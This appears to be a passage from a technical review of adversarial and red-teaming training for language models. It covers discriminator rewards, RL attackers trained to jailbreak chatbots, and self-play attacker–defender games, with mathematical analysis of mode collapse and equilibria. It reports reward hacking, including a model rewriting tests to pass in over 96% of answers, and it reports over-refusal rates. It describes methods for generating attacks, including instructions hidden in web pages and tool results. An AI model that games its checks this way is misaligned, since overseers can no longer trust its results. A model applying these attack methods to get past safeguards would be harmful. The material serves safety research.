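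In the ring of eight clusters, a pool of past samples can discourage the generator from returning to a cluster it has just left. Suppose the generator has just moved from cluster A to cluster B. Without a pool, the best discriminator returns 1 at A, so the generator may go straight back. If half of the negatives still come from A, the best discriminator returns 0.2 at both clusters. Cai and colleagues likewise keep every past answer to stop their critic from forgetting. Using past opponents didn't improve ScratchGAN, so the benefit isn't universal.

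In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of memory by drawing half of the negatives from recent answers and half from a random sample of all earlier ones. They also update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the generator. They say that these measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

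### Adding a discriminator to another reward

Damani and colleagues train models on tasks that have both a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct, and examples of good answers. Their reward is a product:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer passes the verifier}] \times D(\text{answer})$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that the answer came from the examples. A wrong answer earns nothing, however natural it looks.

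Damani and colleagues tested this with a verifier that models could cheat. In Countdown-Code, a model combines given numbers to reach a target and returns a solution file and a test file. It is supposed to leave the test file alone, but it can pass by rewriting the tests. With the verifier alone, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers, and KL penalties of two strengths didn't prevent this. With the discriminator, cheating fell to about 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, and they suspect it fell once the discriminator had learned to recognize it.

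Adding the two rewards worked less well than multiplying them. Suppose an honest attempt fails the verifier with $D = 0.5$, and a cheating one passes with $D = 0.02$. Adding gives the honest attempt 0.5 and the cheating one 1.02, so training would still favor cheating. Multiplying gives them 0 and 0.02, which are almost equal. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, a step Damani and colleagues left out. That division would undo the benefit of multiplying, because if one answer in eight cheats and the rest earn 0, the cheating answer's advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.02.

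The discriminator's input also affects how stable training is. In a story-writing task, a discriminator given whole stories relied on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training steadier.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to restore variety in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. Their model accompanies a melody with chords as a musician plays it. When trained with a fixed reward for harmony, it repeated a few safe chords. They added the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a chord sequence came from real songs. With an optimal discriminator, this reward falls from 0.69 for a sequence that the model plays as often as it occurs in real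 songs to 0.41 for one that the model plays twice as often as it occurs there.

The diversity score rose from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real songs, and harmony improved slightly. Twelve musicians rated the model as faster to adapt and easier to control than an earlier system without a discriminator. After a warmup, the discriminator was updated only when the rewards it had recently given the model averaged more than 1.0, so it received 67 updates while the model received 1,000.

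The discriminator didn't prevent every exploit. When Wu and colleagues removed a set of simple rules, including a penalty for invalid output, the model produced malformed chord sequences that still earned reward.

### Reference answers and red teaming

All these systems use reference samples to define success, whether those are a teacher's answers, expert solutions, human stories or real songs. The references also make a discriminator easy to retrain, because every new answer already has a correct label.

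Red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, has no such labels, so a person or another model must assess the defender's latest responses before the judge can be updated on them. Without reliable labels, training the judge alongside the attacker and defender could reinforce its errors on the responses it already misjudges.

A discriminator trained on a collection of old attacks would reward an attacker for writing prompts that resemble them, whether or not the new prompts work on the current defender. An attacker that fooled it perfectly would only reproduce the collection. Reference answers are more useful for the defender, since developers can collect good responses to harmless requests. For a new attack, though, they would first have to decide what a good response is.

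A pool of old attacks is easier to borrow, because a defender can practise on them even if nobody knows the ideal attack. Developers could also multiply a judge's verdict by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a prompt came from a real user. That might keep attacks natural and varied, but the judge would still decide which ones succeed. In Countdown-Code, the discriminator could make up for a faulty verifier because about 90% of its examples were honest solutions. A discriminator could similarly catch an attacker that learns to fool the judge, but only if developers already had a set of attacks that really worked.

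## Red-team attackers trained against a model that does not change

An attacker can lose most of its variety even if its opponent never changes. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) saw this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, which introduced the practice of training one language model to attack another.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker, another copy of Gopher, wrote questions that might open a conversation. A smaller classifier estimated the probability $r$ that the chatbot's reply was offensive. Neither the chatbot nor the classifier changed while the attacker trained.

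"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first prompted the attacker to list questions, without fine-tuning it. Of 500,000 questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The paper then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked and continued with reinforcement learning, using $-\log(1-r)$ as the reward, where $r$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. To keep the attacker from collapsing to a single question, it added a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$ and gave the reward objective weight $1-\alpha$.

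| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
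| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The attacker trained with the strongest penalty drew offensive replies about as often as the human attackers did, and its questions were about as varied. With the weakest penalty, it drew offensive replies three times as often, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because they posed the same hypothetical scenario.

### Why the best attacker repeats itself

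Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, and $R(x)$ the average reward for that prompt. Without a KL penalty, the attacker maximizes $\sum_x \pi(x)R(x)$. This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest only when the attacker always uses the best attack. If attack A earns 1.0 and attack B earns 0.9, an even split earns 0.95, while always using A earns 1.0.

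A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ changes the objective to

$$\sum_x \pi(x)R(x) - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The probabilities must sum to one, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$. Setting that derivative to zero gives

$$R(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

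*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then renormalized. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. The best attacker then writes A $e^{(1.0-0.9)/\beta}$ times as often as B, which is about 2.7 times at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.01$.

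*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every output above zero if the reference model also gives that output a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the probability can still be so small that the output rarely appears. If the odds against an output B are 22,000 to 1, an attacker that writes 1,000 prompts per batch would produce B about once in 22 batches.

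The formula also suggests why small changes in Perez and colleagues' penalty had such large effects. Their penalty weights, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $0.3$, correspond to $\beta$ of about 0.67 and 0.43. Their reward is 2.3 higher for a question with $r = 0.99$ than for one with $r = 0.9$. If the two questions are equally likely before training, the optimal policy is 32 times as likely to generate the higher-reward question at $\alpha = 0.4$, and 215 times as likely at $\alpha = 0.3$. These ratios are only a rough guide, since real training may stop well short of the optimum.

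The comparison with GANs fails here because collapse has a different cause. A GAN's generator does best by reproducing the whole data distribution, so a collapsed generator has fallen short of its optimum, and better training methods may help it get there. An attacker that maximizes reward collapses because it gets close to its optimum, so better training only makes the collapse more complete. Gradient penalties and optimistic updates can't help either, because they reduce the circling that occurs when two models train against each other, and here the target is frozen.

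Tied rewards should be an exception. If every successful attack earns 1 and every failure 0, the exponential factor is the same for all successes, and the optimum keeps them in the reference model's proportions. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network often can't represent this optimum. A small $\beta$ then pushes it toward the nearly deterministic policies that it can represent.

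Gradient training also favors whichever attack is already more common. Suppose attack A has probability 0.2 and attack B has 0.1, both always succeed, and everything else fails. The average reward is 0.3, so the gradients for the two attacks' raw scores, calculated as in the "cat" and "dog" example, are 0.14 for A and 0.07 for B. The ratio of A to B therefore grows even though A works no better, and without a KL penalty nothing restores the original ratio.

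### Paying for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, first tried to make the prompts more varied by adjusting the penalty weight $\beta$ and the sampling temperature. A stronger penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no setting made them both varied and effective. Raising the temperature as far as 2.0 helped only a little.

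An entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being unpredictable, has a similar limitation. Adding a bonus of weight $\lambda_E$ to the objective above changes its optimum to

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,e^{R(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$$

The bonus acts like a larger $\beta$ combined with a flatter reference model. With $\beta$ and $\lambda_E$ both at 0.01, the bonus lowers the odds of A over B from 22,000:1 to 148:1. The best attacker still writes mostly A, no matter how often it has written A before.

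Hong and colleagues' main remedy is to penalize the attacker for repeating itself. The training program keeps every prompt the attacker has written and lowers the reward for a new prompt according to its similarity to the old ones, measured both by shared word sequences (Self-BLEU) and by sentence embeddings. If the penalty lowers A's total reward by 0.2, to 0.8, B becomes the better choice. The target is still frozen, but the attacker's reward now changes during training.

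The attacker in these tests was a small GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. When the target only had to continue movie reviews, the novelty rewards made the prompts more varied without making them less effective. Against two instruction-following chatbots, the rewards made the prompts more varied and more effective, probably because those chatbots' weaknesses were harder to find. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording.

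The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies rated toxic by a classifier from Llama 2, a chatbot with extensive safety training. Some of these may be classifier errors, because the questions in the published examples are innocent and the replies are more confused or dismissive than abusive. An attacker that searches for novelty will find unusual ways to fool a classifier as well as to attack a chatbot.

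### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach is to stop maximizing reward and give each prompt a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, did this with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method for sampling objects such as sequences or graphs in this way. It minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

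where $Z$ is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\pi_\theta(x) = R(x)/Z$. Here $R(x)$ combines how toxic the target's replies are with how natural the prompt is under the reference model. Because the loss applies to any prompt, whoever wrote it, the attacker can keep learning from old prompts in a replay buffer and from prompts sampled at higher temperatures.

The target distribution is less new than it seems, since Lee and colleagues note that, for sequences, GFlowNets are equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. They also raise the toxicity score to the power $1/\beta$, which brings back the old trade-off between variety and effectiveness. For scores of 1.0 and 0.9, the odds are 2.9 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 38,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.01$. When they varied $\beta$, the GFlowNet lost much of either its variety or its effectiveness. *Beyond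 Mode Collapse* (2026) criticizes FlowRL, a related method for training models to reason, because it still minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to its target, the same divergence that made GAD's limited student concentrate on one good answer rather than two.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected the prompts from the first stage that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original attacker on them by maximum likelihood. Every collected prompt counts equally, so the difference between 1.0 and 0.9 no longer matters. The second stage took about 2 hours, compared with 42 for the first.

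The benefits showed when they trained attackers against one chatbot, Gemma-2b-it, and tried the resulting prompts on ten others. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded with 98% of its prompts on the original target, but the prompts were almost identical. They worked on 91% of attempts against one other chatbot and never against the remaining nine. The two-stage method succeeded 85% of the time on the original target and between 23% and 77% of the time on the others. (Training against many defenders at once, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red, is another way to avoid attacks that work on only one model.)

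The GFlowNet attacker without its second stage succeeded 12% of the time on the original target. The attacker trained with a novelty bonus found no successful prompts, and it also failed against the Llama 2 chatbot on which Hong and colleagues had reported 196 successes. The two teams used different classifiers, which may explain part of the difference in results.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also achieves proportional sampling, but does so by dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. Training balances when this ratio is the same for every outcome, so A and B end up with probabilities of about 53% and 47%. Unlike SeqGAN's bounded reward, the divided reward strongly favors outcomes that are still rare. To apply this to an attacker, one would first have to group prompts into kinds of attack, since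 the probability of any single prompt is tiny.

### A different goal for each attack

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) drew much of the variety in attacks from the goals given to the attacker rather than from the attacker itself. A language model first writes thousands of attack goals, each with its own test of success, and the attacker then receives one goal at a time. Even an attacker that always gives the same answer to the same goal would produce varied attacks, as long as it pursued the goals it received.

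The attacks still shared a style, so Beutel and colleagues gave the attacker several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for making each one differ from the last. They removed the part of each prompt's embedding that reflected its goal, so that the reward would depend on differences in tactics instead of topic. They also penalized length, because the attacker could otherwise increase its measured variety by adding arbitrary text.

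Their targets were versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and a moderation model judged whether its replies were unsafe:

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus of Hong and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals and a reward for new styles | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

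Giving the attacker separate goals lowered its success rate only slightly and increased diversity fivefold. But the attackers often ignored the goals. When Beutel and colleagues counted only attacks that achieved the assigned goal, the success rate fell to 0.15 for the attacker with separate goals and 0.03 for those trained on several attempts. The reward combined a test for the goal with the moderation score, and the attackers learned to optimize the moderation score.

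This problem didn't arise when the attackers hid instructions in web pages or tool results, where each goal's own test was the only measure of success. Those attacks succeeded between 32% and 42% of the time and were almost as varied as attacks produced by prompting alone.

### Retraining the target

The remedies so far change the attacker's reward or its instructions. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, changed the target:

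1. An attacker trains against the current target with the GFlowNet loss, and the program stores every prompt that succeeds.
2. The target writes refusals to all the stored prompts, and fine-tuning teaches it to give them.
3. The program resets the attacker to its original weights, empties its replay buffer and returns to the first step.

After about five rounds, variety stops increasing. A final attacker then learns by maximum likelihood from the prompts of all rounds.

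This method can collect different attacks even if each attacker collapses onto one. At $\beta = 0.01$, the first attacker would write almost nothing but A. Once the target refuses A, A earns almost no reward and B becomes the best attack, so the next attacker collapses onto B, and the stored prompts contain both.

Yun and colleagues sorted the prompts into the 11 hazard categories of Llama Guard 2, the classifier that also supplied the reward. Against a small Qwen chatbot, Active Attacks found prompts in six categories, while plain reinforcement learning, the novelty bonus and the ordinary GFlowNet each ended up with prompts in only one. Sentence embeddings had partly hidden this narrowness, because prompts about the same hazard can differ in wording. The count of six may be too high, because one of the published examples is an ordinary medical question that the classifier labeled as specialized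 advice.

The safety-training results are stronger evidence. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen chatbot to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, 31% of the prompts from Active Attacks still succeeded. When they fine-tuned it to refuse the Active Attacks prompts instead, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded. The 31% figure had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across three runs, but the averages over four chatbots were similar, at 28% and 0.2%. Both methods used the same number of reward queries, and retraining the target added only 6% to the training time. The Qwen chatbot's scores on six general benchmarks barely changed.

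A changing opponent drives a GAN's generator from mode to mode, but in Active Attacks it widens the attacker's coverage. The difference is in what each system retains from earlier in training. Each round of fine-tuning in Active Attacks includes all the earlier prompts, so old attacks should stay unrewarding, whereas a GAN's discriminator soon stops penalizing a cluster that the generator has left. The final attacker in Active Attacks also learns from every round, while a GAN keeps only its latest generator.

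Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't by itself make the attacks more varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker narrowed to a few framings even while its defender was learning, and that two methods for keeping its token choices unpredictable didn't solve the problem.

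## Self-RedTeam and the equilibria of the jailbreak game

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in June 2025. Unlike Bullwinkel and colleagues, they found that a learning defender kept the attacker's prompts varied. They also proved that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium, but the proof helps only if training reaches one. In the Dirac-GAN, training circles the equilibrium instead.

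### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender. In each role, the model writes private reasoning and then a public answer, and only the public answer reaches the other role. WildGuard, a safety classifier, judges whether the attack prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

The defender gains $h$ for a harmless response and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the exact negative of the defender's total:

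| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender refuses | Defender answers harmlessly | Defender answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $h+f$ | $h-f$ | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | $h-f$ | $h+f$ | $-h+f$ |

Two smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles earn one for following the required format, and the attacker earns the other if its prompt matches the seed in being harmful or harmless. Because the same weights learn from opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues standardize the scores separately for each role, which they found critical.

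Training on the game alone made the models worse at conversation. The win rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, fell from 37% to 21%. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on answers that the original model gave to harmless prompts, which raised the win rate to 38%.

An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks. Measured by sentence embeddings, Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied. But self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so training the defender alongside the attacker isn't enough by itself to keep attacks varied. This fits what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw.

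To measure what the live attacker adds to safety, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks, with the same additional fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the training seeds:

| Model | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 87% | 66% | 54% |
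| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86% | 57% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 74% | 51% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 68% | 26% | 21% |

The live attacker helped every model, but fixed attacks account for more than half of each improvement. On DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts that people shared online, training on fixed attacks did slightly better than training against the live attacker for all four models.

### What the safety theorem assumes

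The theorem concerns a simplified game with rewards between −1 and 1. The defender receives −1 for an unsafe response, at least 0 for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a refusal, because refusing is safe but unhelpful.

Suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt at an equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward could be no higher than that. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

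This proof assumes that the response to each prompt is fixed, but language models sample their responses. For sampled responses, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If a perfect answer earns 1, a defender could give it half the time and a harmful answer the other half, and still meet this bound. The full guarantee still holds for prompts where no safe response earns more than a refusal, because any chance of a harmful answer would then pull the average below 0.

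The training rewards also differ from the theorem's. In the first table, a refusal earns at least $h-f$ and a harmful response at most $f-h$, so the proof still works if $h$ is larger than $f$. Otherwise, a harmful response can earn as much as a refusal when the judge labels the prompt harmless, as it might with a well-disguised attack.

Liu and colleagues treat the format and faithfulness rewards as approximate limits on what each player may do, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of these limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless prompts, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts could replace it in the proof if it can tell which prompts are harmful.

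Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. By the end of training, the defender responded harmlessly to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. But X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, succeeded against the 14B model in 66% of cases, down from 76%. The game has only one turn, so even an exact equilibrium would not cover such attacks.

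### The defender moves second

The defender reads the prompt before choosing a response. If the defender can treat each prompt separately, its best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. A GAN's discriminator also sees each sample before scoring it, but the right score depends on how often the generator produces such samples.

Paulus and colleagues use the order of moves to argue that the game has exactly one equilibrium. They assume tabular policies and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for both players. Let $R_D(x,y)$ be the defender's reward for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. As with the KL-penalized attacker trained against a frozen target, the best defender is

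$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,e^{R_D(x,y)/\beta}$$

The penalized objective is strongly concave in these probabilities, which means that it curves downward in every direction and has a single maximum. The attacker's probabilities don't appear in the solution. The attacker therefore faces a known opponent, and its own problem also has a single solution. For a seed $s$ and attacker reward $R_A$, it is

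$$\rho^*(x\,|\,s) \propto \rho_{\text{ref}}(x\,|\,s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[R_A(x,y)]\right)$$

This solves the game in two steps, and the defender has no reason to revise the first step after the second. The argument holds for any reward $R_A$, so the game doesn't have to be zero-sum.

Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful prompt 80% of the time, and the defender earns a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues use, the best defender's odds of refusing are $\frac{0.2}{0.8}e^{10}$, or about 5,500 to 1. These odds are the same whether the attacker sends the prompt constantly or almost never. In gradient training, the prompt's frequency affects only how fast the defender learns this response.

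Without the attacker's KL penalty, the attacker might never send some prompts, and any response to those would be equally good for the defender. The defender's penalty leaves a small chance that the defender complies, so this equilibrium is not quite as safe as the theorem's.

### Two attacks and a limited defender

A small example shows when the players circle. The attacker has two attacks and uses A with probability $a$ and B otherwise. The defender refuses A with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. It earns 0 for refusing and −1 for complying, so its average reward is

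$$V = -a(1-p) - (1-a)(1-q)$$

The defender's gradient is $a$ for $p$ and $1-a$ for $q$. Neither is ever negative, so training never makes the defender refuse less. The attacker moves toward whichever attack the defender refuses less often, which shifts the defender's training toward that attack. Both $p$ and $q$ rise to 1, and no attack succeeds.

Now suppose the defender has a single parameter, and refusing A more often means refusing B less often, so that $q = 1-p$. The reward becomes

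$$V = 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(p-\tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12$$

This is matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The defender wins by blocking the attack the attacker chose. Apart from the constants, this is the bilinear game $xy$, so the players circle the equilibrium at $a = p = \frac12$.

Suppose training starts at $a = 1$ and $p = \frac12$ with very small steps. The defender learns to block A, the attacker moves to B, the defender learns to block B, and the cycle repeats. The attacker's success rate swings between 25% and 75%. If a developer stops training when the defender blocks only A, an attacker that adapts afterwards will succeed every time with B.

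A KL penalty damps the cycle. If both reference models are evenly split between their two options, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are $-4\beta \pm 2i$, so the players spiral in toward the equilibrium. But the equilibrium stays at one half only because the reference models are evenly split, and half of all attacks still succeed there.

Replaying old attacks is another possible remedy. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) also trains one model in both roles, but it stores past attempts and concentrates on those that earned low rewards. In the first version of the example, replay would help the defender keep refusing A while it learns to refuse B. In the second version, replay could only push the defender toward an even split, because no setting of the parameter blocks both attacks.

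A large language model can refuse two attacks at once, but each update changes its responses to many prompts, so it probably lies between these two cases. Self-RedTeam's training curves look more like the first case, since the defender improved steadily while the attacker's success declined. However, the runs lasted only 200 steps, which may be too short to reveal a slow cycle.

### When a prompt hides its seed

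Even a defender with unlimited capacity can cycle if it lacks information. Paulus and colleagues' judge compares the defender's response with the original seed, preferring one that steers away from the request if the seed is harmful and a helpful one if it is harmless. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium defender in their derivation depends on the seed and whether it is harmful, whereas the defender they train has to infer both from the prompt.

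Consider a request for a program that clears old records from a government server. An attacker could write it from a harmful seed about deleting government files or from a harmless one about maintaining them. If half of all seeds are harmful, the probability that prompt $x$ came from a harmful one is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{\rho(x\,|\,\text{harmful})}{\rho(x\,|\,\text{harmful})+\rho(x\,|\,\text{harmless})}$$

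This has the same form as the optimal discriminator, with prompts from harmful seeds in place of real data. The defender can still treat each prompt separately, but it has to average its reward over the possible seeds, with weights that depend on the attacker. The first step of the two-step solution therefore now depends on the second.

To see the effect, suppose there are two wordings that suit either kind of seed. The attacker uses the first wording with probability $m$ for harmful seeds and $n$ for harmless ones. The defender refuses the first wording with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. It earns 1 for refusing a request from a harmful seed or answering one from a harmless seed, and −1 otherwise. Its average reward is

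$$V = (m-n)(p-q)$$

which is again a bilinear game. If harmful seeds lead to the first wording more often, the defender learns to refuse that wording. The attacker then switches to the second wording for harmful seeds and the first for harmless ones, and the defender has to reverse its choices. The defender has a separate probability for each prompt, yet the players still circle.

At equilibrium, $m = n$ and $p = q$, so both kinds of seed produce the same prompts and the defender is right half the time. Similarly, at a GAN's equilibrium, the generated samples match the data and the discriminator can only guess. The analogy is therefore closest for requests whose intent the defender can't determine from the text.

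How often this happens depends on how much the two kinds of prompt overlap. Both systems reward the attacker for staying faithful to the seed, which should leave many harmful requests recognizable. If every prompt revealed its seed, $\mu(x)$ would always be 0 or 1 and the uniqueness argument would hold again. But some requests, such as those about computer security, can be worded the same way whether their purpose is harmful or harmless.

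Self-RedTeam largely avoids the problem because its refusal reward depends on the judge's label for the rewritten prompt, not on the seed. The defender's reward therefore depends only on the prompt and response, as the uniqueness argument requires. But if the judge mislabels a disguised harmful request as harmless, the defender loses $f$ for refusing it.

### Refusing everything

A safe equilibrium may also be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that always refusing can be an equilibrium strategy in the theorem's game. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe response earns more than 0. The defender can't do better than refuse, and the attacker can't make a defender that always refuses earn less than 0, so neither gains by changing its strategy.

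An oracle, a defender that gives the best possible response to every prompt, is at the other extreme and is also at equilibrium against this attacker. Both defenders earn exactly 0, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, although La Malfa and colleagues present the two as the defender's lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs. The oracle is better only on harmless prompts, which this attacker never sends, so the game's payoff doesn't measure whether a defender is useful.

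This objection applies to the theorem but much less to Self-RedTeam's training. A quarter of the training prompts are harmless seeds that go to the defender unchanged, whatever the attacker does. Refusing one of them earns $h-f$ and answering it earns $h+f$, so always refusing cannot be a best response. If helpful answers to harmless prompts earn more than refusals, the KL-penalized game of Paulus and colleagues also rules out always refusing, because its unique equilibrium favors those answers.

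The reward doesn't prevent excessive refusal, however. Before training, the Llama model in Liu and colleagues' tests answered 98% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. After training without private reasoning it answered only 53%, and with private reasoning and the additional fine-tuning it answered 94%. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version using the public Self-RedTeam code and measured only 73% on similar prompts, so the problem may return when others repeat the method.

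### Shared weights

Paulus and colleagues object to using one model for both roles because a model that can write harmful attacks, given the right instructions, is itself unsafe to release. La Malfa and colleagues make a different argument, that sharing weights weakens the attacker. Let $V$ be the defender's average reward when both roles use the weights $\theta$. They define the defender's objective as $V$ and the attacker's as $-V$, and give the sum of the two gradients as

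$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_D(x,y)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

The formula can't be the sum of the two gradients if the objectives are $V$ and $-V$, because those gradients cancel exactly. It is correct only if each role's gradient passes through just the text that role writes, which is the response for the defender and the prompt for the attacker. Self-RedTeam trains this way, so the formula describes its update but not the gradient of the stated objectives.

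The corrected version shows how the roles affect each other. Let $g_D = \mathbb{E}[R_D\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)]$ be the defender's update direction and $g_A = -\mathbb{E}[R_D\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)]$ the attacker's. The full gradient of $V$ is $g_D - g_A$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the two updates change $V$ by

$$\eta\left(\|g_D\|^2 - g_D\cdot g_A\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\left(g_D\cdot g_A - \|g_A\|^2\right)$$

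With separate weights, the overlap $g_D\cdot g_A$ would be zero. With shared weights, a negative overlap means that each role's update undoes some of the other's learning, as La Malfa and colleagues fear, while a positive one means that training the defender also makes the attacker stronger. The derivation doesn't determine the sign. When the model takes both steps together, the overlap cancels, and $V$ changes by $\eta(\|g_D\|^2 - \|g_A\|^2)$, as it would with separate weights. So the roles can interfere, but it doesn't follow that sharing weights weakens the attacker.

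La Malfa and colleagues also point out that a successful defense makes the model less likely to write the same attack again. They see this as the model avoiding prompts it can already handle. But a separate attacker would also learn to abandon attacks that fail, which is how it finds better ones.

### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play

The stronger evidence comes from experiments. La Malfa and colleagues' alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and gives the attacker and defender separate adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They train the adapters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. Each adapter adds about 1% to 3% to the model's size, and updating one leaves the other unchanged.

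In tests on 100 harmful requests against the original Qwen models, the separately trained attacker succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attacker succeeded 18% and 9% of the time. When each method's attacker faced the other method's defender, the separately trained attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes.

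These results support separation, but sharing weights is not the only difference between the methods. Self-RedTeam updates all of a model's weights, while the alternative updates only small adapters and uses different learning rates. The smaller Self-RedTeam attacker also often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of writing an attack. The separate attackers' prompts were much longer, averaging 233 tokens at 3B against 59 for Self-RedTeam. Training a single adapter for both roles would show more clearly how much of the gain comes from separation.

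The defenders' results depended on model size. This table gives attack success rates on two sets of disguised harmful prompts:

| Model | Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | WildJailbreak | 95% | 89% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | HarmBench | 24% | 16% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | WildJailbreak | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | HarmBench | 23% | 16% | 16% |
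| Qwen2.5, 14B | WildJailbreak | 85% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | HarmBench | 12% | 6% | 9% |

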